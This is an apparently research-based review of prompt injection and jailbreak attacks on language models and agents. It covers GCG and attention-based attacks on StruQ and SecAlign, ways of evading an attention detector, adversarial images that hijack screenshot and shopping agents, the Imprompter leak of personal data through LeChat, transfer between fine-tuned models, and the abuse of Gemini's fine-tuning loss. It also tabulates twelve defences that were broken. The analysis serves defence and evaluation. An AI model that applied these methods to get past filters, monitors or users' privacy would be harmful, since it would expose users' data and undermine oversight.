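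One of their targets was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a downloadable filter that a deployer might put in front of a bot. The attacks tried to make the filter classify harmful questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as safe. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new questions, and the best agent-written one on 80%. Each attack was limited to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, which a current data-centre graphics card can perform in about 50 minutes at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The questions were not prompt injections, so the 80% success rate doesn't directly apply to a bot that reads web pages. But the result confirms that an attacker can run the same kind of search against a public filter as against a public model.

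### Models trained to ignore instructions in data

The markers that separate a deployer's instructions from a web page have too little effect on ordinary models. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences presented at security conferences in 2025, use further training to try to correct this. Both reserve special tokens to mark where the instructions end and the data begins, and filter those tokens out of incoming text so that an attacker cannot forge them.

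StruQ and SecAlign train the model differently. StruQ starts from a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and trains it on two kinds of example. In the clean examples, the model learns to answer a legitimate instruction. In the others, the data also contains an injected instruction, and the model learns to ignore it and answer the legitimate one. SecAlign starts from a model that already follows instructions. Its training set pairs each input that contains an injected instruction with two responses, a desirable one that answers the legitimate instruction and an undesirable one that obeys the injected instruction. Direct preference optimisation then changes the weights to make the desirable response more probable relative to the undesirable one.

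In their developers' own tests, StruQ and SecAlign both brought the success rate of hand-written injections close to zero. SecAlign also brought the success rate of GCG close to zero. Jia and colleagues give StruQ's original result against GCG as 4%, while Pandya and colleagues give about 60%.

Pandya and colleagues suspected that SecAlign's good result came from a weakness in GCG. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads, small components of which a typical model has over a thousand, spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. The weights govern how much each earlier token contributes to the result. The researchers reasoned that a model would obey the attacker's instruction if it attended to nothing else. For one head, they therefore defined the loss as

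1 − Σ<sub>*j*∈*J*</sub> *A*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *J* is the set of positions that the attacker's instruction occupies and *A*<sub>*j*</sub> is the attention on position *j*. They added up these losses over the heads, giving more weight to heads that strongly affect the probability of the target and none to the least influential three quarters. The program minimised this attention loss for 350 rounds and then ran ordinary GCG for the remaining 150.

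The attack was tested on SecAlign versions of two models, using 40 examples from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. In each example, the attacker's instruction to print the word "Hacked" came at the end of the data. GCG was run with the same number of rounds, candidates and tokens as this attack.

| Tokens the attacker could vary | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, attention attack | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, attention attack |
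|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of up to 70%. With only 40 examples, a result near the middle of the range could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. SecAlign's developers had allowed the attacker 20 tokens after the instruction. Pandya and colleagues added more in front of it, and on Llama-3-8B the first five nearly tripled the success of both attacks, an effect too large to dismiss as chance. Someone who owns a web page has room for thousands of tokens. The researchers therefore argue that developers of a defence should report how fast the attack success rate grows with the number of tokens the attacker is allowed, rather than a single figure.

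StruQ did worse. On its Mistral version, plain GCG with 20 tokens broke 28 of the 40 examples, and the attention attack then broke 10 of the remaining 12, for a combined success rate of 95%. On its Llama-3 version, plain GCG broke 23 of the 40, and the attention attack broke 8 of the remaining 17, for a combined rate of 78%.

Jia and colleagues had a different complaint, that the original tests relied almost entirely on the single instruction to print "Hacked". They instead paired ordinary tasks. A model might have to correct the grammar of a passage while the injected text contained an instruction to judge the sentiment of a review. They used two benchmarks, one drawn from seven language tasks and the other from multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. They scored how well the model completed the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. Their GCG results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct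 come from 50 pairs on the first benchmark and 25 on the second.

| Model | Language tasks, standard GCG | Language tasks, adaptive GCG | MMLU, standard GCG | MMLU, adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The adaptive version gets around the filter that removes special tokens. The attacker uses the weights, which are required for this step, to find the ordinary tokens closest to the special ones in the model's internal representation, then uses those as fake markers. This is a subtler form of the marker forgery that Zhan and colleagues studied, and it would still work if the tokenizer were set to treat real markers as plain text.

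Hand-written attacks did much worse in the same study. The strongest common template scored 0.52 and 0.46 on the undefended model, and between 0.03 and 0.14 on the two defended ones. The training therefore protects a bot from attackers who copy a known phrase into a comment, who may well be the majority, but it protects far less against those willing to search for an effective attack.

StruQ and SecAlign also make the model's output worse. A judging model chose the StruQ version's answers over the original model's only 22% of the time, and the SecAlign version's 36% of the time. On the language tasks without an attack, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. A news group would notice the decline in its summaries.

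Later models in the same line are still vulnerable. *Claudini* tested attack methods on Meta-SecAlign, a newer version that Meta built on Llama-3 models, using 50 AlpacaFarm instructions and the "Hacked" target. The best agent-written methods succeeded every time on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning. The agents had developed these methods on small, unrelated models, with random tokens as the target. The search procedure worked on Meta-SecAlign too, but it still needed that model's own weights to find each hostile string.

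### A detector that watches the model's attention

One recent defence did much better in its developers' tests. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small detector to monitor it. As the model writes the first 32 tokens of its response, the detector records how much attention each head gives to every token of the web page. It uses these records to score each token for signs of an injected instruction, then averages the scores over neighbouring tokens. If more than five tokens in a row look suspicious, it raises an alarm and deletes them so that the model can do its task with the remaining text.

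Hand-written attacks on five open-weight models of 6 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 61 to 86% of the time without the defence and at most 0.2% of the time with it. On Llama-2-7B, the defence cut the success rate of standard GCG, a white-box attack, from 94% or more to between 0 and 7%, depending on the dataset.

Standard GCG is not an adaptive attack, since it is not designed to evade the detector. The team also ran an adaptive version, adding a second term to GCG's loss to favour text that made the detector label every token of the page as clean. This attack succeeded in 93 to 99.5% of cases without the defence and in 0 to 5% with it.

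A plausible reason for this resistance is that a model presumably has to attend to an instruction to obey it, and the detector detects that attention. Pandya and colleagues' attention attack, which pulls as much attention as possible onto the hostile instruction, might even make detection easier.

But an earlier detector based on the same idea failed. Jia and colleagues attacked Attention Tracker, which calculates a score from how much the model attends to its legitimate instruction. They added an evasion term to GCG, much as Zhong and colleagues did. When GCG could change only the string in front of the injected instruction, the detector missed 66% of attacks on the language tasks and all of them on MMLU. When GCG could also rewrite the instruction, the detector missed 96% of attacks on the language tasks. Every text that evaded the detector in the first test also made the model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct,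 do what the attacker wanted. The newer detector should be harder to fool because it learns from many attention heads and judges single tokens, but the idea the two detectors share clearly isn't enough on its own.

The adaptive test by Zhong and colleagues was also fairly light. It used one search method on one model for 500 rounds, the usual number for an attacker with no detector to evade. The search had to make the injection work and evade the detector within those rounds, and it may have run out of them. Results on Llama-3-8B give some reason for doubt. An attack in which a second language model rewrites the injection in plain language, with at most 20 tries, still succeeded 19% of the time with the detector in place. The team did not report results for the white-box attack on that model. SecAlign also looked nearly perfect against GCG until other researchers tried harder to break it,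 and no outside group appears to have tested the newer detector in a comparable way.

A deployer who hosts an open-weight model can use the detector because they have access to the model's internal attention values, which someone who rents a closed model usually cannot see. The main drawback is false alarms. The detector flagged 0.5 to 2.4% of harmless texts similar to its training data, but on unfamiliar kinds of text it flagged as many as 12.5% for Llama-2-7B and 21.5% for Falcon-7B.

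### Images that steer agents which read screenshots

The news bot reduces pages to plain text, so pictures cannot affect it. Many newer agents instead take a screenshot of the page and pass it to a model that accepts images. This makes the search easier. A program can shift the colour of a pixel by a tiny amount, which it cannot do with a token, so the gradient is an accurate guide. There are also thousands of pixels to adjust instead of 20 tokens. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image that minimises the same kind of loss as before, subject to

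|δ<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

The limit ε is small enough that a person sees little or nothing wrong with the picture.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested such an attack on agents that use Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model from Meta, to operate a Windows computer. The researchers altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. They wanted to make the model write a program, 33 or 52 tokens long, that would fill the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. The agent's software runs such programs automatically.

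Patches made for one request and one screenshot worked every time in that setting. They still worked in 31 to 100% of cases when the user asked for something else, but never when the icons or neighbouring posts changed. The team then made patches for 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. This took 20,000 to 28,000 steps with eight examples each, or up to 224,000 evaluations, about as many as GCG needs. These patches worked on every unfamiliar combination of request and screenshot when the model always output its most probable token, and in 75 to 90% of cases with ordinary random sampling.

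These tests placed the post at the top of the feed. In a harder version, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to find the social media site itself, so its input also included a record of its earlier steps. The attack succeeded between 38 and 67% of the time on unfamiliar screens in this version. The attack also depends on the model. A single patch made for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth version that was not used to make it.

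An agent that shops or books on the web is harder to attack because the number of the attacker's item changes whenever the site rearranges its listings. The agent usually numbers the items on a page and has the model choose which number to click. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, generated many versions of each page, with the attacker's picture in different places and among different competitors, and searched for one alteration that worked across them. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer the software uses. An answer might include a paragraph of reasoning, but the software keeps only "click" and a number. Aiming for only those words shortened the target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average, and raised success from 70% to 92%.

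The 92% success rate is an average over 2,250 tasks, four agent set-ups and six open-weight models. The attacker controlled one picture, such as a product photo, and did not know what the user would ask for. The best of three earlier attacks, adapted to the same tasks, reached 17%. When the team let one agent finish its tasks, it completed the purchase or booking with the attacker's item in 87% of them. The main results come from page layouts that the search had used, but new layouts lowered the success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files, which many sites do, lowered the success rate to 75%.

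The team swapped in the pictures locally, in a browser it controlled, and never uploaded them, so the 87% figure doesn't account for pictures that a real shop's moderation and image processing would have stopped. The oldest of the six models dates from 2023, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. Pictures made for one model worked on models from a different family in only 4.5 to 24% of cases.

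Other attacks require different amounts of control over the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists WebInject, which alters the whole page, and MIRAGE, which alters only confined regions such as advertising slots. MIRAGE would suit an advertiser who cannot change the rest of the site. All of these images contain little suspicious wording for defences to detect. *WARD* (2026), which describes a detector for web agents, says it may miss such attacks because they contain no explicit instruction. Its developers concentrate on visible or readable injections, which they consider more realistic and easier to spread across the open web. That seems a fair judgement about most attackers at present, but it does not help defend against those who have a copy of the model.

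### How the tests differ from an attack on the news bot

The white-box tests on StruQ and SecAlign assume an attacker who knows the entire input (*s*, *u* and *d* in the loss function), including the deployer's instructions and everything else on the page. Pandya and colleagues call this assumption "often unrealistic" but use it because it represents the strongest possible attacker. Someone attacking the news bot knows *d* if they own the page, can guess *u*, and has to invent *s*.

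To build rehearsal under many invented system prompts into the search, the program can minimise the sum of the losses:

L(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> L<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)

where L<sub>*k*</sub> is the loss under the *k*th prompt. Zou and colleagues used this approach for jailbreaks. They optimised one string over 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The image studies do the same with screens and user requests. They therefore come closer to real conditions than the text studies in this respect, even though they still give the attacker the agent's own code. For text injection against a retrained model such as SecAlign, the success rate under an unknown system prompt remains an open question, and it is probably lower than the figures in the tables.

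The hostile text also has to reach the model intact. GCG produces a list of tokens, but a web page consists of characters, which the bot's tokenizer may split into different tokens. In the tests on SecAlign, the hostile text always came last in the data. On a real page, other people's replies may follow it, or the bot may cut the page off before reaching it. Each condition the attacker has to allow for makes the search slower and harder.

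Most of the models in these experiments have between 4 and 13 billion parameters, and many were already old when the researchers attacked them. Size alone does not protect a model, since *Claudini*'s best methods did better against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign (100%) than against the 8-billion one (92%). They were given ten times as much computation for the larger model, which allowed roughly the same number of evaluations. There is less evidence on models that reason at length before they answer. An attacker of such a model has to either control what comes after hundreds of tokens of unpredictable reasoning or prevent the reasoning. The attack on gpt-oss-safeguard prevented it by choosing a target output in which the filter gives its verdict without reasoning first.

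The word "Hacked" is a convenient target because a script can check for it, but it isn't what a real attacker would want a bot to say. A false news item with a link is longer and has to sit inside a correctly formatted tool call. If the attacker wants the bot to reveal stored notes, the target can't be fixed in advance, because the attacker doesn't know what the notes contain. Pandya and colleagues left that case to future work. These harder targets might lower the success rate, but standard GCG did better against SecAlign on the varied tasks of Jia and colleagues than on the "Hacked" test with the same number of tokens. The screenshot attacks also produced 52-token programs word for word. Tests that use the artificial target may therefore understate the danger in some cases and overstate it in others.

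## Whether an attack built on the public model works on the deployed one

An attacker who develops an attack on a copy of the news bot's model does not know the bot's exact setup. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker built it on. White-box success rates matter to a deployer only to the extent that the attacks transfer.

Attackers throw away texts that fail on their own copy, so the rate that interests them is

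P(works on the bot | works on the copy) = P(works on both) / P(works on the copy)

Suppose a search method succeeds on the copy 40% of the time, and on both the copy and the bot 20% of the time. If the attacker publishes only the texts that work on the copy, half of them will also work on the bot. A study that reports only the 20% understates the risk from an attacker patient enough to keep searching until a text works on the copy.

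### From open weights to a commercial chatbot

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on products with real users. Their main target was LeChat, Mistral's chatbot. When LeChat's model wrote a link to an image, the user's browser fetched the image automatically, sending anything written in the link's address to the server's owner. The team wanted the model to pick personal details out of a conversation and put them in the address of an image on a server they controlled. The image would be invisible, so the user would see an empty reply.

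The attack text was built on Mistral-Nemo, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, using a modified version of GCG. The search scored each candidate on a range of conversations instead of one. It gave extra weight to the exact opening of the link, because a malformed link does nothing, and it could avoid English words to hide the text's purpose from human readers. The result looked like multilingual gibberish.

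The team did not know which weights LeChat ran but assumed these were close to the public ones. The product's responses also contained code blocks and search results, which the practice conversations lacked. They tested the attack on 25 new conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, averaging 7.4 personal details each.

| Measure | Local copy | LeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model wrote a working link | 100% | 100% |
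| Share of the leaked items that were personal details | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of the personal details that leaked | 47.0% | 41.2% |

The paper's headline success rate is nearly 80%, which matches the local figure in the second row. On LeChat that figure was 70%. All 25 conversations leaked something, on average about three of their seven or so details, so neither percentage is the share of conversations in which the attack worked. A plain English version of the same instruction produced a working link in 44% of conversations on LeChat and 40% on the local copy. The search therefore more than doubled the rate, and the advantage persisted on LeChat.

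Attacks transferred less predictably to ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. Fu and colleagues built two attack texts on GLM-4-9B, the open model from the same developer. On ChatGLM, one text produced a link in 96% of conversations but never leaked a personal detail. The other leaked 63% of the details, compared with 17% on the local copy of GLM-4-9B. The researchers suspect that ChatGLM ran a much larger model than the public one. If so, the local results were of little use for predicting what would happen on ChatGLM.

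In all these tests, the team entered the hostile text as the user's own message, as if the user had copied it from a site where people share prompts. They mention web pages as another route but didn't test it. The same text might well have been less effective on a web page, because text there has lower priority than a user's message.

Mistral learned of the attack on 9 September 2024, rated it medium severity, and four days later stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses. The programmer Simon Willison, who reported the fix in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024), thinks every chat interface should do the same. The fix blocked the data's route out but did not change the model, which could presumably still be prompted to write the link. A bot that can fetch pages has a similar route, because it can send data out in the address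 of a page it requests.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

If the news group had trained its model further on old summaries, the attacker would have the parent of the deployed model. In *One Leak Away* (2025, since revised), Tan, Wen and colleagues measured how much protection such training gives. They fine-tuned eight public chat models separately on each of five datasets of general instructions, programming tasks or school mathematics, producing 40 descendants. They then tested jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the descendants refused almost all of these requests.

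The table gives success rates averaged over the five descendants of each public model. For attacks built on a model other than the one tested, the rates include only requests for which the attack also worked on the model it was built on.

| Parent of the attacked models | GCG, built on the attacked model | GCG, built on the parent | GCG, built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Tan and colleagues' method, built on the parent |
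|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

Ordinary GCG kept between a third and just over half of its success when the attacker had the parent model instead of the deployed one. The method that Tan and colleagues designed for transfer did better on every model family than GCG did with the deployed weights. Fine-tuning is therefore a real obstacle, but a small one if the attacker plans for it. The Llama-2-7B row suggests that a simple way to do this is to include a fine-tuned descendant in the search. A search that used both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B,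 which is fine-tuned from it, transferred much better to other descendants than a search on the parent alone.

The results suggest that descendants inherit some weaknesses from their parent and share others with unrelated models. GCG texts built on the true parent transferred better than texts built on unrelated models. With the researchers' own method, the parent was also usually the best source, but many attacks from unrelated models still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Llama-2-13B was a poor source, with an average success rate of about 37% on other families. Texts built on Qwen-7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek-7B than on one of Qwen-7B's own descendants.

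The parent's internal activations provide better evidence for inheritance. The team trained probes on them to predict whether a text that worked on the parent would also work on a descendant. For the Llama-2-7B family, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more on a descendant not used in their training. So whatever makes a text transfer is at least partly present in the parent before anyone fine-tunes it.

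The team also tested a way to stop attacks built on the public model from working on the deployed one. Before fine-tuning, the deployer secretly reorders and rescales parts of the network in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. On the four model families tested, this cut the success rate of the team's own attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. The size of the effect is surprising because the altered model has the same weaknesses as the public one until fine-tuning starts, so the whole difference must arise during a short period of further training. Ideally, another group would repeat the experiment before a deployer relied on this method.

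The team fine-tuned the models only lightly, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate, but reports similar results for other settings. Attacks on two 70-billion-parameter models succeeded 52 to 64% of the time, though for those models the team trained only LoRA adapters, not the full weights. A larger reason to doubt that these results apply to the news bot is that the attacks were jailbreaks, which do not depend on an exact output format. The LeChat result shows that attacks requiring an exact format can transfer, at least between closely related models.

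### Compression, hidden prompts and surrounding text

Many deployers run a quantised copy of a model, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits. Two studies differ on how much this affects whether an attack built on the public model still works.

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested jailbreaks built on the full version of Vicuna-13B against two compressed versions, using 56 questions. By human judgement, GCG's success rate fell from 93% on the full model to 43% on the first compressed version and 48% on the second. A hand-written role-play prompt succeeded 70% of the time on the full model, and 70% and 63% on the compressed versions. Failure to transfer explains only part of GCG's drop, because GCG reached only 66% even when run directly on the first compressed version. The result also depends on the judge. According to an automated judge, full compliance with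 GCG rose from 41% of questions on the full model to 63% on that same compressed version.

Tan and colleagues found that changing a model had almost no effect on their attack's success. They applied the attack to models fine-tuned on one dataset, then changed those models in several ways. In another test, they gave extra safety instructions to models descended from four families. The table shows how much the attack's success differed from the unmodified case.

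| Change to the deployed model | Change in attack success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | −5 to +1 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | −3 to +6 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights | 0 to +4 |
| Output watermarked | −2 to +3 |
| Further training on human preferences | −13 to −5 |
| Examples of refusals added to the input | −4 to −2 |
| Safety reminder added to the input | −5 to −2 |

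With 100 requests per model, shifts of a few points could easily be chance. Only the further training on human preferences stands out, because it lowered the attack's success rate for all eight families.

The two studies used different kinds of text, which probably explains much of the disagreement. GCG tends to stop at a string that only just works on one exact set of weights, so rounding those weights can break it. The texts in *One Leak Away* read more like natural language, and a filter that looks for improbable strings caught none of them. Hand-written attacks work on many models, so attacks in ordinary sentences must keep working despite small differences between models.

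Full and compressed copies of a model can react differently to the same string. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (*Jagged Robustness*, 2026) searched for a string that would jailbreak the compressed, 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B while the full version refused. On 64 test requests, the string raised the number of compressed-model answers that began with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and the number of full-model answers that began with a refusal from 14 to 33. But much of the compliance was superficial. Over all 426 test requests, the share of harmful answers rose only from 44% to 46% on the compressed model and fell from 36% to 33% on the full one. This attack was weak, but a developer who tests only the full version could miss an attack of this sort.

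Compression is one of the easier differences for an attacker to deal with, since a search can cover several public compressed versions at once.

A system prompt is harder to obtain, and there is little direct evidence on how much protection a secret one gives. The closest evidence comes from the refusal examples and safety reminder in the table. The attacker did not anticipate them, and they lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 5 points, but they were warnings about harmful requests and had nothing to do with summarising news. Rougher evidence comes from LeChat, where Fu and colleagues never saw the system prompt but their text still produced a link every time.

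Text around the injection affects whether an attack works if the search for the injection did not account for that text, as the screenshot attacks showed. The LeChat injection worked after conversations that were not used in the search because the search had used similar ones. Someone attacking the news bot could run the search on sample pages and replies, which are free to collect. Much less is known about the effect of text that comes after the injection, such as later replies under the same post.

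### Unrelated models

An attacker who cannot tell which model a bot runs needs an attack that transfers between model families. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* made this look easy in 2023. Its adversarial strings, built with the GCG method on two to four small open models, also jailbroke commercial systems, including GPT-4, although Claude 2 was more resistant than the others.

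Later tests were less favourable to the attacker. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested optimised strings among 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models aligned by training on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings built directly on them, while models aligned only by imitating good answers were easy to jailbreak. Tan and colleagues similarly found that strings built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B succeeded less than 3% of the time on descendants of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-13B is a larger model from the same release as Llama-2-7B, so a shared brand name does not guarantee transfer.

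*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the main negative result for images. The study tested more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. An optimised picture always jailbroke the model it was built on, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had almost no effect on any other. Building one picture on eight models at once didn't make it more effective on a ninth. Transfer was no better between models that shared a language model or an image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers.

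Some transfer appeared only between near-twins. The team scored how harmful and useful the answers were, on a scale where the attacked model reached about 87.5%:

- Three models that started from identical components and saw extra training data scored 40 to 60%, up from about 15% without the attack.
- The same model after three passes through its training data, when the attacker had the version from after one pass, scored about 40%, barely above its normal 30%.
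- A model trained in two stages instead of one showed no effect at all.

When the attacker had eight models closely related to the target, an image built on all eight scored close to the maximum, except against the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that they failed to find transferable attacks, which does not prove that none exist. The attacks on screenshot and shopping agents were similarly limited.

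Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to raw input can transfer between models because all models receive the same input, while changes to a model's internal representations do not transfer because each model arranges its representations differently. In their tests on image classifiers, changes to the pixels fooled other classifiers, but changes made directly to an internal layer fooled hardly any classifier except the one attacked. A language model receives an image only after an encoder and a connecting layer have converted it into an internal representation, so for the language model, an image jailbreak may be more like an internal change than a change to raw input.

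### Pictures that change what a model sees

An attacker can sometimes get a bot to publish something false by making it mistake one picture for another. Attacks of this type transfer from the public model to the deployed one far better than attacks that need the bot to obey an instruction.

Many systems that handle images build on CLIP, a family of public models trained to match images with captions. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, showed that such systems inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Using only public CLIP encoders, they made barely visible changes to images that caused errors in more than 20 other models, which captioned images, answered questions about them, located objects or divided scenes into regions. Some of these models used an encoder with a different design from those used in the attack. But the researchers did not choose which errors the changes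 caused.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did choose. They used the same public encoders against commercial models whose weights and designs they did not know. Let *f* be an encoder, *x* the altered picture and *t* a picture or phrase that the attacker wants the model to see. The program looks for the *x* that maximises

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> similarity(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*))

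while keeping every colour value within 8 levels out of 255 of the original, for most pictures. The technique is about ten years old, and the team deliberately did not improve it, to show how little an attacker needs.

Researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing and the September 11 attacks, so that the encoders matched them with the phrase "fake news". They then asked each commercial model five times whether each picture was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% of answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. In another test, they altered portraits of ten public figures to resemble one another. The four models that would name people failed to recognise the real person in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the attacker's chosen person in 22 to 54%.

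The version of Grok that answers questions under posts on X is a bot much like the news group's, except that it also reads pictures. In one demonstration, a post recommended foraging for mushrooms. It included a picture of a deadly mushroom, the death cap, altered so that the encoders would represent it as an edible oyster mushroom. When another user asked Grok to confirm the advice, it did. The post contained no instructions for Grok, so training a model to ignore hidden instructions would not have helped.

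Visible text in a picture weakens the attack, because these models read text well. When the team altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, except when the question was about what the article said. Pictures of medicine boxes needed changes four times as large. The alterations can be noticeable at high resolution. The team also picked suitable pairs of pictures by hand, but an attacker can do the same, and can test variants from a private account before posting one.

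Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply. A news group that rents a closed model to analyze readers' pictures faces much the same risk as xAI, because the attacker needs only the public encoders.

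## Laboratory attacks that do not need the weights

The case against running a bot on an open-weight model depends on the assumption that hidden weights would protect it. Experiments in which the attacker lacks the weights or does not use them show how strong that protection is. Such an attacker works without gradients, usually without exact probabilities, and without a private copy of the model to test on.

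### A loss value from the developer's own service

Developers of closed models often let customers fine-tune them by uploading pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The service reports a training loss, which is close to the quantity that GCG minimises. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to attack Google's Gemini models.

The researchers set the learning rate, which governs how far each example moves the weights, so close to zero that training left the model practically unchanged. They then uploaded 1,000 drafts of a hostile text, each paired with the output they wanted, and got back 1,000 losses. The service shuffled the examples first, but it used the same shuffle for every upload of the same size. The researchers worked out the order by uploading one prompt many times with increasingly garbled answers, whose losses should rise steadily. This method got 7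 to 8% of positions wrong, an error rate low enough for the search to work.

The reported loss was also not quite the right number. By comparing it with probabilities from another Google service, the team concluded that it had roughly the form

reported loss = *K*(*x*) + *l* × (average loss per output token)

where *l* is the length of the output and *K* depends on the input *x* in a way they could not determine. *K* differs between drafts, so the ranking is noisy when the output is short. Even so, the draft with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best.

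The program placed 20 adjustable tokens on each side of a handwritten injection. In each round, it used one training job to choose which position to change and a second to choose the new token. After 45 rounds, or 90 jobs, it had scored about 90,000 drafts without computing a gradient, compared with the 256,000 that GCG usually scores.

The team tested 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta, and averaged the results over 20 responses to each. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

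| Model | Handwritten injection | Search with random numbers | Search with losses | Time per injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 15 hours |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 60 hours |

The control achieved a little under half of the improvement. It still used the model's answers to pick the best of its 45 texts, so it was itself a crude black-box attack. Training was free at the time, and the other charges for all the attacks totaled less than $10.

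These rates assume an attacker who knows the rest of the input, because the team optimised each text for one particular prompt. Google had earlier searched for texts that would work on many prompts and, according to Labunets and colleagues, reached a success rate of at most 9% with 15 million queries. Some goals also remained difficult, such as sending the user to a fake password page, which worked only about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

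Google learned of the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025 it raised the minimum learning rate from about 10<sup>−45</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> and the minimum batch from one example to four, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single draft. OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January, before the team had reported anything to it. Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so the success rates are weak evidence about its current ones. The repair is more relevant to the choice between open and closed weights, because Google shut off the signal for every attacker by changing two settings, which no developer can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

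### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 defences, most of them published with attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They used four kinds of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort. In each, the attacker proposes texts, scores their effects, keeps the best and revises them.

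In the search attack, a program gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a selection of earlier attempts, along with the target's responses and a second model's scores out of ten, and prompted it to write better ones. The program stopped after 800 attempts. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model made five attempts at a time, and training then changed its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

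| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
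| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
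| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

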